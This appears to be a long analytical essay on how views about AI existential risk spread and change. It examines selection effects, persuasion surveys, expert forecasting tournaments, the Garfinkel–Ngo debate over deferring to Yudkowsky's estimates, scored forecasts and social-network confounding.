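Sempere's own estimate was still around 10 percent. Sempere admits the post's obvious weakness, which is that it was partly a reaction to views that were common around Yudkowsky's institute between 2016 and 2019 and that perhaps nobody holds now. Sempere also saw that the effect the post described could apply to the post itself, because the AI safety community could easily spend several weeks answering something that took a few days to write.

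### How the doubters drop out

The economist Philip Trammell has described how a group can come to consist mostly of believers without anyone reasoning badly (reposted on LessWrong by Noosphere89, 2025, in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*). People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and each person judges their strength with some random error. Those who find the arguments too weak leave. The rest raise their remaining objections, hear a second round and decide again whether to stay. After a few rounds, most of those left believe the claim, partly because people who overrated the arguments were more likely to stay.

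Suppose the case for a claim has five steps, and 80 percent of people accept each step, independently of the others.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

Of the 410 people who heard the whole case, 328 (80 percent) believe it. If all 1,000 had heard it to the end, only 33 percent would have accepted every step. Whichever step a sceptic rejected, the believers can also truthfully say that most people who considered it found it convincing. Sempere had noticed enthusiasts saying that each newcomer rejected their account of AI doom for a different reason, so they had to persuade people one at a time. The model predicts this, but we would also expect it if the newcomers were all making different mistakes.

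Now suppose the argument is better, and 90 percent accept each step. Among people who hear the last step, 90 percent believe the claim, up from 80 percent, a difference that an observer might not notice. Among everyone who started, the share who believe it rises from 33 to 59 percent. This second measure is therefore much more informative, but nobody can calculate it without keeping track of the people who left.

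The model assumes that people judge each step separately, but they may not. Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment in which people read essays about AI risk and rated several steps of the argument. Some essays concentrated on particular steps, but no essay was clearly more persuasive than the others on any step. This may be because readers who became more worried in general raised their estimates for everything, but the data were too noisy to tell. If many people accept or reject the case as a whole, they don't drop out in the way Trammell described.

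Noosphere89 quotes a comment that suggests another way a group can lose its critics, even if nobody has bad intentions. If a movement's early claims are implausible, critics leave before they reach the later ones, which then go unchallenged. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, because critics don't bother to read the leader's work and followers conclude that nobody can refute it.

### An evening at Harvard

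In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. Soares talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who works on science education in Harvard's physics department, then led a 35-minute conversation, raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

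About 180 people came, and 89 of them can be matched across both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, so its midpoint rose from 50 to 70 percent. This overstates the change, since 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times and the mean rose only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

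| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had no prior familiarity.)

We would expect roughly this pattern if people were responding to arguments. Someone who has already taken an argument into account shouldn't move when they hear it again, so newcomers should move most. The result for experts is weak evidence on its own, because even if experts were as likely to move up as people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8 percent chance that none of the ten experts would.

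The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of wanting to agree with a speaker one has just heard. The answers were anonymous, which helps a little. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study, and Kestin ran the conversation. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left early because they weren't convinced, the matched sample exaggerates the change. The second survey came straight after the event, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

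Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was already about 34 points above that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, a gap more than five times the change during the event. Some of the gap must come from the assumption of unimpeded development and the fixed answer ranges, and some from the progress of AI since 2023, but much of it probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk.

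Prior familiarity with the arguments didn't predict people's starting estimates either. Those who knew only a little were about as worried at the start as those who knew a lot, so their high estimates can't have come from careful study. They may have come from headlines, friends, or their own use of AI.

### Do short readings change minds?

People who hadn't chosen to attend a talk changed their views less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of Americans, who gave their p(doom) before and after reading one of eleven arguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rise was 1.3 points.

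One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. Much of the change in estimates was therefore probably noise, and people's ratings of an argument were a poor guide to whether it had changed their minds.

In an earlier round, where AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. The round was very small, and AI Impacts ran it at a different time from the version without counterarguments. Still, the results suggest that a reading list can raise or lower people's estimates depending on whether it includes replies, so it matters if nobody has had time to write good replies.

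The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. It gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe, and the median respondent had started at 11 percent. As a commenter pointed out, people may have moved towards the experts' number, which for most of them meant moving down. The result therefore doesn't show that the public fails to defer to experts.

More alarming material changes some attitudes. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of three articles on catastrophic risks. After reading it, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether it changed their views about humans losing control of AI. Alarming articles may therefore make people more pessimistic about AI without changing their p(doom) much.

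AI experts' concern barely changed in the survey behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, in which Severin Field randomly assigned respondents one of four readings. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction, served as a control. Concern rose slightly overall, with no significant difference between the readings. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 for each reading, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

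### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps a short article isn't enough to change an expert's mind. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that 22 people, whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together because they disagreed about AI, spent eight weeks in 2023 reading, writing forecasts and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

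The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to arguments they heard during the project.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both groups giving about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100.

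The sceptics and the concerned group started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. People may well have had these attitudes before they heard of AI risk, though a few years in AI safety could also teach someone to think as the concerned group does.

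The sample wasn't independent of the network the founders built, because the concerned experts had been referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Small changes of mind are also common when scientists work with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scientists who had done so reported changing their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers.

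Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants which future events would change their estimates most. For both groups, one of the most informative was whether their peers changed their minds, which suggests that participants expected to be influenced by people as well as by arguments. This could be sensible, since peers may have noticed something new, but it could also keep a whole group's estimates unchanged while each member waits for the others to change theirs.

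If newcomers change their views after an hour and committed people hardly change theirs after eight weeks, whoever introduces someone to the subject has an unusually large influence. In AI safety, founders have often made that introduction, through a book or a course based on their ideas. The comparison between the Harvard audience and the forecasters is loose, because they differed in many other ways.

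### Are worried experts better informed?

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

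"Instrumental convergence" is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21 percent of respondents said they knew the term at least fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. Similarly, among people who knew about "scalable oversight", or ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

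Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, far more than knew the term "instrumental convergence".

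The correlation is weak enough that the safety researchers in the sample, who differ greatly from everyone else, may explain much of it. They learn these terms as part of their job, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. All nine of their published averages are exact sevenths, so the group probably had only seven members. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers, those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest.

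Even if the link is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Learning about alignment may make people more concerned, as Field suggests. People who are already worried may be more likely to read about alignment and pick up its vocabulary than people who find the idea silly. Or people may join a network and learn both the terms and the usual estimates from the same friends and colleagues.

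Sempere thought the network mattered a lot. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, often raised their estimates, which Sempere took as a sign of social pressure. Sempere had also been involved in a rationality camp for young people, and concluded that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to new ideas, whether right or wrong. An instructor said the camp had tried to reduce this effect since 2019. The commenter who had disagreed with Sempere about the arguments thought people find it hard to take an idea seriously when it sounds like science fiction, and that it helps to have time to think it through and peers to discuss it with. Under either explanation, people who move to the Bay Area would become more worried.

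### What would separate the explanations?

The three explanations make different predictions about people who join the field.

| Explanation | Estimates before joining | Effect of the arguments alone | Effect of the network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge produces concern | Ordinary | Large | Small |
| Concern produces study | Already high | Small | Small |
| The network produces both | Ordinary | Small | Large |

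The organizers of an introductory course could test these predictions. They would ask applicants for their estimates before the applicants had read anything, and compare these with the estimates of similar people who hadn't applied. They would then randomly assign applicants to the full course, the readings without a discussion group or mentor, or a waiting list. A year later they would ask everyone again, including the people who had dropped out.

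Comparing applicants with other people at the start would show how much of the concern came before the course. Comparing people who got only the readings with those on the waiting list would measure the effect of the arguments, and comparing them with people who took the full course would measure what the group and the mentor added. A fourth group could get the same readings along with replies that critics had worked on full time. If this group ended up much less worried, the usual choice of readings would explain part of the course's effect.

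Researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a study would need about 340 people in each group to answer the final survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups. A fellowship that takes a few dozen people at a time would be too small, but an introductory course with thousands of participants could be large enough.

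## How much weight does a founder's own estimate deserve?

Without an experiment like that, a newcomer who wants a probability may ask what the field's founders think. In April 2022 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in an essay usually known as "Death with Dignity" that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that the best people could hope for was to die with dignity. Two months later, researchers argued at length in public about how much weight to give such an estimate from a founder.

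### Garfinkel's argument

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, began the dispute with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else. He also took the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent. But he thought people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who had studied the subject for a long time.

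His evidence was Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts, which had been wrong. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to destroy the planet would arrive by 2010, and thought someone was virtually certain to misuse it. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights. With little computing power, the team would build an AI that could reprogram itself and soon overtake the rest of the world. To support this forecast, he argued that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte and that a small improvement in brain design separates people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel thought these reasons were far too weak for such an extreme forecast.

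By the early 2010s, Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 percent. The main argument at the time assumed that AI would advance very suddenly, which many researchers have since come to doubt. Even if the danger is real, he may have been more confident than his arguments justified. Garfinkel thought that at each stage Yudkowsky held a dramatic belief about technology too confidently.

The nanotechnology example is old, and Yudkowsky has publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel counted it anyway because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast, which is also that a new technology is very likely to kill everyone soon.

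Garfinkel also argued that having an idea first doesn't make a person's probability for it reliable. The first person to take seriously the theory that COVID leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers have usually thought about their subject for longest, which is a reason to listen to them. But they may be attached to their idea, and one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows. Someone like Holden Karnofsky, who dismissed the danger before coming to accept it, has at least shown that he can change his mind. (Yudkowsky showed the same when he turned to safety.)

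### What Garfinkel conceded

Garfinkel told readers from the start that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. After the discussion, he said he should also have explained that he had formed a poor impression of Yudkowsky's record while reading old documents and then used the examples that first came to mind. He also accepted that the post hardly defended its main claim. It gave reasons to defer to Yudkowsky and reasons not to, but never showed that they cancelled out.

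Garfinkel still believed that the record showed a substantial bias towards overconfidence, and that deference to Yudkowsky was changing people's views. He thought "Death with Dignity" had caused a strong reaction despite containing few real arguments, and he couldn't imagine it having nearly as much effect if someone else had written it. This is only one person's impression, but it describes deference in the strict sense.

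### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, who counts Yudkowsky among the founders in his four waves, voted against the post and replied underneath it. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and that many people rely on him too heavily, but he thought Garfinkel had applied the wrong standard. Weather forecasters answer a question that somebody else has defined, whereas Yudkowsky had to notice the question when hardly anyone was asking it. Ngo wrote that for that kind of work "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that most researchers with cleaner records have never made a large claim, and that people with hindsight underestimate how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's place.

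Suppose a founder makes forty bold claims and is right about thirty of them, while a cautious colleague makes two and is right about one. A critic could list ten mistakes by the founder and only one by the colleague, even though the founder was right more often. Counting errors alone is therefore unfair to the founder. But if the founder was 95 percent sure of all forty claims, ten mistakes still suggest overconfidence.

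Ngo also disagreed about what deference is for. He thought its main use is to decide which ideas and arguments to take seriously, because there are far more ideas than anyone can investigate. The exact probability matters less, and a reader can correct it for overconfidence. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10 percent. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's confidence to 45 percent, then give that figure about 30 percent of the weight and everyone else's estimate the rest, for a result of about 20 percent.

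Garfinkel's proposal can give nearly the same answer. If Yudkowsky is one of ten researchers with equal weight and the other nine say 10 percent, the average is 18 percent. With a hundred researchers, the average would be 11 percent, so the two proposals differ much more in a large field.

Ngo's best argument may be his warning against penalising bold errors. Someone who reports an independent impression will usually sound more extreme than someone who has already moved towards everyone else's view. Readers who reward moderate estimates will therefore defer to people who are themselves deferring, and the original thinkers will lose influence.

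He was less convincing when he cited the effective altruism community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, which he called much more compelling evidence than Garfinkel's examples. The community would have moved the same way if its members had deferred to Yudkowsky, or if it had recruited people who already agreed with him.

Garfinkel replied that he had never denied Yudkowsky's originality. He wrote that nearly everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously, so they now needed to know whether the risk was 5 percent or 99 percent.

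Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used pandemic prevention to show why the size of the estimate matters. Preventing an engineered pandemic protects humanity's long-term future only if AI doesn't destroy that future anyway. A funder who puts the chance of AI doom at 50 percent should therefore halve the long-term value of work on pandemics. A funder who puts it at 99.99 percent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, should divide that value by 10,000. Others guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95 percent, which would still mean dividing by 20.

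Ngo answered that a funder should divide the money among worldviews and spend each share on what matters most under that worldview, instead of settling on one probability. Shah pointed out that the funder would still have to choose the shares. Ngo's advice suits a researcher looking for a neglected problem, but a government deciding how much to spend on that problem can't avoid estimating a probability.

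### Can anyone score the record?

A month before Garfinkel's post, the LessWrong user Jotto complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that Yudkowsky had implied he was an excellent forecaster without giving anyone a way to check. Jotto wanted forecasts published in advance, with probabilities and terms clear enough for everyone to agree on the result, and enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for changing their minds slowly, but he didn't publish his own forecasts there. He had said he thought naming particular years was harmful, and he feared that turning his intuitions into probabilities would make them worse.

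Yudkowsky defended himself in the comments. In April 2022, when Metaculus users moved their date for an early form of AGI about five years closer, he had asked what their forecast would look like in three years, implying that it would move again. The forecast moved by the same amount again within a month, and he claimed this as a successful prediction, "if something of a meta one". Another commenter replied that most Metaculus users would also have expected a change of that size within three years, so he deserved little credit.

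That June, Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) listed 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky and 27 of disagreement. Christiano agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no existing plan was especially likely to prevent this without many changes. But he thought researchers could learn a lot from experiments before the danger became acute, and that AI would speed up safety research before it could improve itself explosively. He found many of Yudkowsky's claims "wildly overconfident".

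Christiano later put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. If Yudkowsky's figure is 95 percent, his odds are nearly 70 times as high, though the two agree on much of the argument. A reader can therefore accept many of a founder's ideas without coming close to the founder's estimate.

Christiano also proposed a test. If the past twenty years had given Yudkowsky good evidence for his intuitions, he should be able to predict new events better than people who don't share them. The test may not settle much, because according to *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), they differ partly over what kinds of argument people should listen to.

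### The record by late 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano did agree on one bet, about whether, by the end of 2025, an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more and Christiano put it at 8 percent, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

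In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google entered officially and had its result certified. Each system solved five of the six problems, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, and prediction market odds had implied that a gold that year was unlikely. Christiano confirmed that he had lost his bet with Yudkowsky, though Yudkowsky had also thought a gold unlikely.

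Some people closer to the technology did worse. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

The table adds some forecasts from other people in these debates.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Nanotechnology able to destroy the planet by 2010 | Wrong |
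| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His team builds AI that surpasses people, probably by 2010 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team with little computing power sets off an intelligence explosion | Unsettled, but looks unlikely |
| Hanson, 2008 | AI can use CYC, a hand-built database of facts, well before it can use ordinary writing | Wrong |
| Ajeya Cotra, 2020 | AI algorithms become about 30 percent more efficient each year | Far too low |
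| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2021 | A year-by-year account of AI up to 2026 | Largely right |

Hanson was right to stress computing power and data, and the leading AI projects now cost billions of dollars. But he also said it was "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have made that idea look much less far-fetched. Christiano judged that Yudkowsky had done better on how far AI would get and how general its methods would be, and that Hanson had done better on several other important points.

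Cotra's report estimated that AI might transform the world around 2050. Yudkowsky said at the time that this was too late. A retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, credits Cotra with more or less predicting the boom in data centres. But algorithms had improved by about 200 percent a year. Over five years, that makes them about 240 times as efficient, compared with less than four times at the rate Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been right about the date and at least partly right about the importance of new ideas, though he greatly underestimated the computing power.

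Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, may have the best forecasting record here. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls his forecasts "frighteningly accurate", although that is an interviewer's judgement. A mixed record may also be better than it sounds. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu recalls checking well-known futurists' predictions in 2022 and finding that both the predictions and the reasoning were generally wrong.

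People who worried about AI have mostly predicted well how fast it would advance, but Yudkowsky did poorly at predicting how those advances would come about. None of the forecasts whose dates have passed was about whether people would lose control of AI.

### A sceptical founder

Yann LeCun, who helped invent the neural networks behind modern computer vision, deserves as much credit for originality as anyone in this dispute, but his forecasts are mixed too. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models could correctly answer questions about situations like this.

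He may still be right about something broader. *“AI教父”杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in Seoul in October 2026 LeCun accepted that language models do very well at programming and mathematics. But he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He expects the next breakthrough to come from "world models", systems that learn to predict what happens in the physical world. Later that month he and Randall Balestriero posted a study claiming, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size.

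LeCun has a stake in this argument. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes how he left Meta to build world models at his own company. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was raising $1 billion for it while warning that other AI companies faced a bubble. Sceptical founders can become attached to their ideas just as worried ones can.

Even if LeCun's research succeeded completely, it would do little to support his estimate of less than 0.01 percent for an existential catastrophe. If world models succeed where language models fail, people will have built a more capable kind of AI and will still need to keep control of it. Geoffrey Hinton's personal estimate is over 50 percent, which implies odds about 10,000 times higher than LeCun's, so a reader who decides to trust the pioneers of modern AI still has to choose between them.

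### Why a few resolved forecasts say so little

Christiano had worked out in advance how much the olympiad bet should change people's trust in him and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano did, so the AI's win favours Yudkowsky's judgement by a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano's by only 92/84, or about 1.1. One commenter thought a factor of two was far too large and suggested 1.05. Christiano agreed that people needn't change their trust in either of them much, since each had spent only a few hours on the question and it had little to do with their main disagreements.

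The medal itself mattered much more to Christiano than who had predicted it. He said beforehand that the medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent.

A small example shows why even a long record of good forecasts may reveal little about a catastrophe. An outsider would put the risk at 5 percent, but a founder says 90 percent. The outsider considers three possibilities equally likely:

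- The founder is reliable about both AI progress and catastrophe.
- The founder is reliable about AI progress only.
- The founder is reliable about neither.

If the founder is reliable about catastrophe, the outsider should accept the founder's estimate of 90 percent, and otherwise stay at 5 percent. Averaging over the three possibilities gives a starting estimate of 33 percent. The founder then makes bold predictions about AI progress. Someone reliable about progress has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, and someone unreliable has a 40 percent chance.

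| Predictions that came true | Chance the founder is reliable about catastrophe | Outsider's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| None resolved yet | 33% | 33% |
| 4 out of 4 | 48% | 46% |
| 100 out of 100 | 50% | 47.5% |
| 2 out of 4 | 24% | 25% |
| 0 out of 4 | 1% | 6% |

Successful predictions about progress make it unlikely that the founder is unreliable about both progress and catastrophe. But they can't show whether the founder is reliable about catastrophe as well as progress, because the founder would predict progress equally well either way. After the first four successes, the next 96 raise the outsider's estimate by little more than one percentage point. Only the catastrophe itself, which can happen only once, could directly test the founder's judgement about it.

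Failures matter more in this example because it assumes that nobody can be reliable about catastrophe but unreliable about progress, which helps Garfinkel's case. Yudkowsky's defenders see him roughly as someone who is good at recognising dangers but bad at predicting when and how technology will arrive. If the outsider adds this as a fourth possibility, as likely as each of the others, the founder's record on progress is no evidence of how reliable they are about catastrophe. The dispute between Garfinkel and Ngo depends partly on how closely these two skills go together, and we can't learn that from a handful of old forecasts.

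### What the number adds to the arguments

A founder's estimate is most useful to people who know little about the founder's reasons. Someone who has read and checked the arguments already has most of the evidence behind the estimate, and should move further toward it only if the founder has knowledge that isn't in the published work, such as an intuition built up over years. Yudkowsky has published a great deal, and as Garfinkel notes, he doesn't ask people to defer to him. Christiano accepted that years of work could give Yudkowsky good intuitions that he can't fully explain, but wanted to see them lead to better predictions or more careful arguments.

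## Can influence be told apart from evidence?

Garfinkel thought people were deferring to Yudkowsky, while Ngo saw the community's move towards Yudkowsky's views as evidence for those views. Statisticians who study social networks have shown that even error-free records of who knew whom, and who believed what and when, usually can't settle this kind of disagreement.

### Why records of contacts and beliefs are not enough

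*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might jump because Joey's example inspires him. Or the two may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills may make them both jump. Or the bridge may be falling down with both of them on it. In all three cases Ian jumps after Joey, but stopping Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge only if Ian is copying him.

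Now replace the boys with a mentor and a student. Suppose a trait that nobody has recorded, such as a readiness to trust long theoretical arguments, affects both whom people work with and how likely they think a catastrophe is. In this diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

mentor's belief last year ← mentor's trait → they work together ← student's trait → student's belief this year

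Suppose a mentor and a student chose to work together because they have a similar trait, and that trait affects what each of them believes. The mentor's belief last year will then predict the student's belief this year, even if the mentor has no influence on the student. Real influence would produce the same kind of correlation. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong extra assumptions, no analysis of the records can determine how much of the correlation comes from influence.

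Shared evidence can also look like influence. Ogburn (2017), in *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data*, imagines two students, Cam and Sam, who live in a neighbourhood where fast food restaurants replace the grocery store and the gym. Cam gains weight quickly and Sam a few months later, so it looks as though Sam caught the habit from Cam. In AI safety, a new language model can likewise change several people's views at different times. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed within months of each other after seeing the same generation of systems, and an analyst who knew only the dates and that they were old colleagues might conclude that one had persuaded the other.

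Some obvious corrections fail. Adjusting for what the student believed before meeting the mentor isn't enough, because a trait can take years to show its effect. Two people who start with a risk estimate of 5 percent and trust theoretical arguments may both reach 30 percent after three years of reading, even if they never discuss the subject. Or an analyst could look at one-sided ties, in which a student names a mentor but the mentor doesn't name the student. This isn't enough either. Influence should run mainly one way in such ties and produce a lopsided correlation, but Shalizi and Thomas showed that lopsided correlations can appear without any influence if the people whom others name differ systematically from the people who name them, as founders surely do.

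Recording more traits helps, but the analyst can never be sure of having recorded enough. One study of how an online service spread matched users on 46 characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas point out that a trait outside that list could still have affected both people's friendships and their choices.

Researchers can also mistake influence for an effect of personal traits. If similar people associate and copy one another, a belief that starts by chance in one part of a network will become common among people with the traits found there, even if those traits don't affect belief. Copying among similar colleagues could therefore have produced the link between psychologists' tolerance of ambiguity and their theoretical camps.

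An analyst can measure influence if the records capture either every trait that affects belief or every trait that affects who associates with whom. The second condition is easier to meet, because an organisation that assigns people to mentors at random knows exactly why each pair came together.

### One survey, two very different fields

A small example shows why this matters to an outsider. Suppose a hundred researchers belong to five lineages of twenty. In log-odds, the variance of their estimates is 1.5 between lineages and 1.0 within them. The share of the spread that lies between lineages is then

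1.5 / (1.5 + 1.0) = 60 percent

The differences between lineages are large. If the average lineage puts the risk at 10 percent, a lineage one standard deviation above average puts it at about 27 percent, and a lineage one standard deviation below puts it at about 3 percent.

This 60 percent could arise with or without any influence from the founders, so it may not be the share of the disagreement that they caused. Perhaps the newcomers' views had nothing to do with which lineage they joined, and each founder then moved all twenty followers by the same amount. Or perhaps a hundred people each formed an estimate alone, and then joined whichever group already agreed with them.

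The two histories give the outsider very different amounts of information. If the founders moved everyone, the variance of the average estimate is 1.5/5 + 1.0/100 = 0.31. One independent estimate would have a variance of 2.5, so the hundred researchers count as 2.5/0.31, or about eight, independent opinions. If people only sorted themselves into groups, the outsider still has a hundred independent opinions, because joining a group didn't change anything they had worked out. (This assumes that sorting affected which lineage people joined, but not whether they entered the field.)

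A third possibility is that the lineages have seen different evidence. One may run experiments in which AI systems deceive their users, while another builds robots that can't reliably open doors. Their disagreement would then be useful, and an outsider would want to combine what they know.

Five lineages are also too few to measure the share well. Even if we knew each lineage's average exactly, the 95 percent interval for the 60 percent figure would run from about 35 to 93 percent.

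### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Organised debates come closer to a test, since researchers can record what people believe before they meet. The largest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

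The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. Finally, they saw another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. The institute offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

These were the medians on AI. A catastrophe here means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity.

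| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only eight times for 2100. So part of the disagreement was about how soon AI could become dangerous, though people also find it very hard to choose between probabilities as small as the two 2030 estimates, 0.02 and 0.0001 percent.

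If AI safety's founders had caused the gap between experts and superforecasters, we might expect to see it only on questions about AI. The groups did differ most on AI in percentage points. But in relative terms they were about as far apart on extinction from nuclear war, where the experts' median was 0.55 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.074 percent, a factor of seven. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, which a general outlook on danger would explain well.

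A social network could also explain it, if its members worry about every kind of catastrophe. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament can't show whether the meetups made people more worried or attracted people who already were.

Selection may have continued during the tournament. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. This is a guess, since nobody tested the participants' personalities, but a dropout rate that high makes the experts' median hard to interpret.

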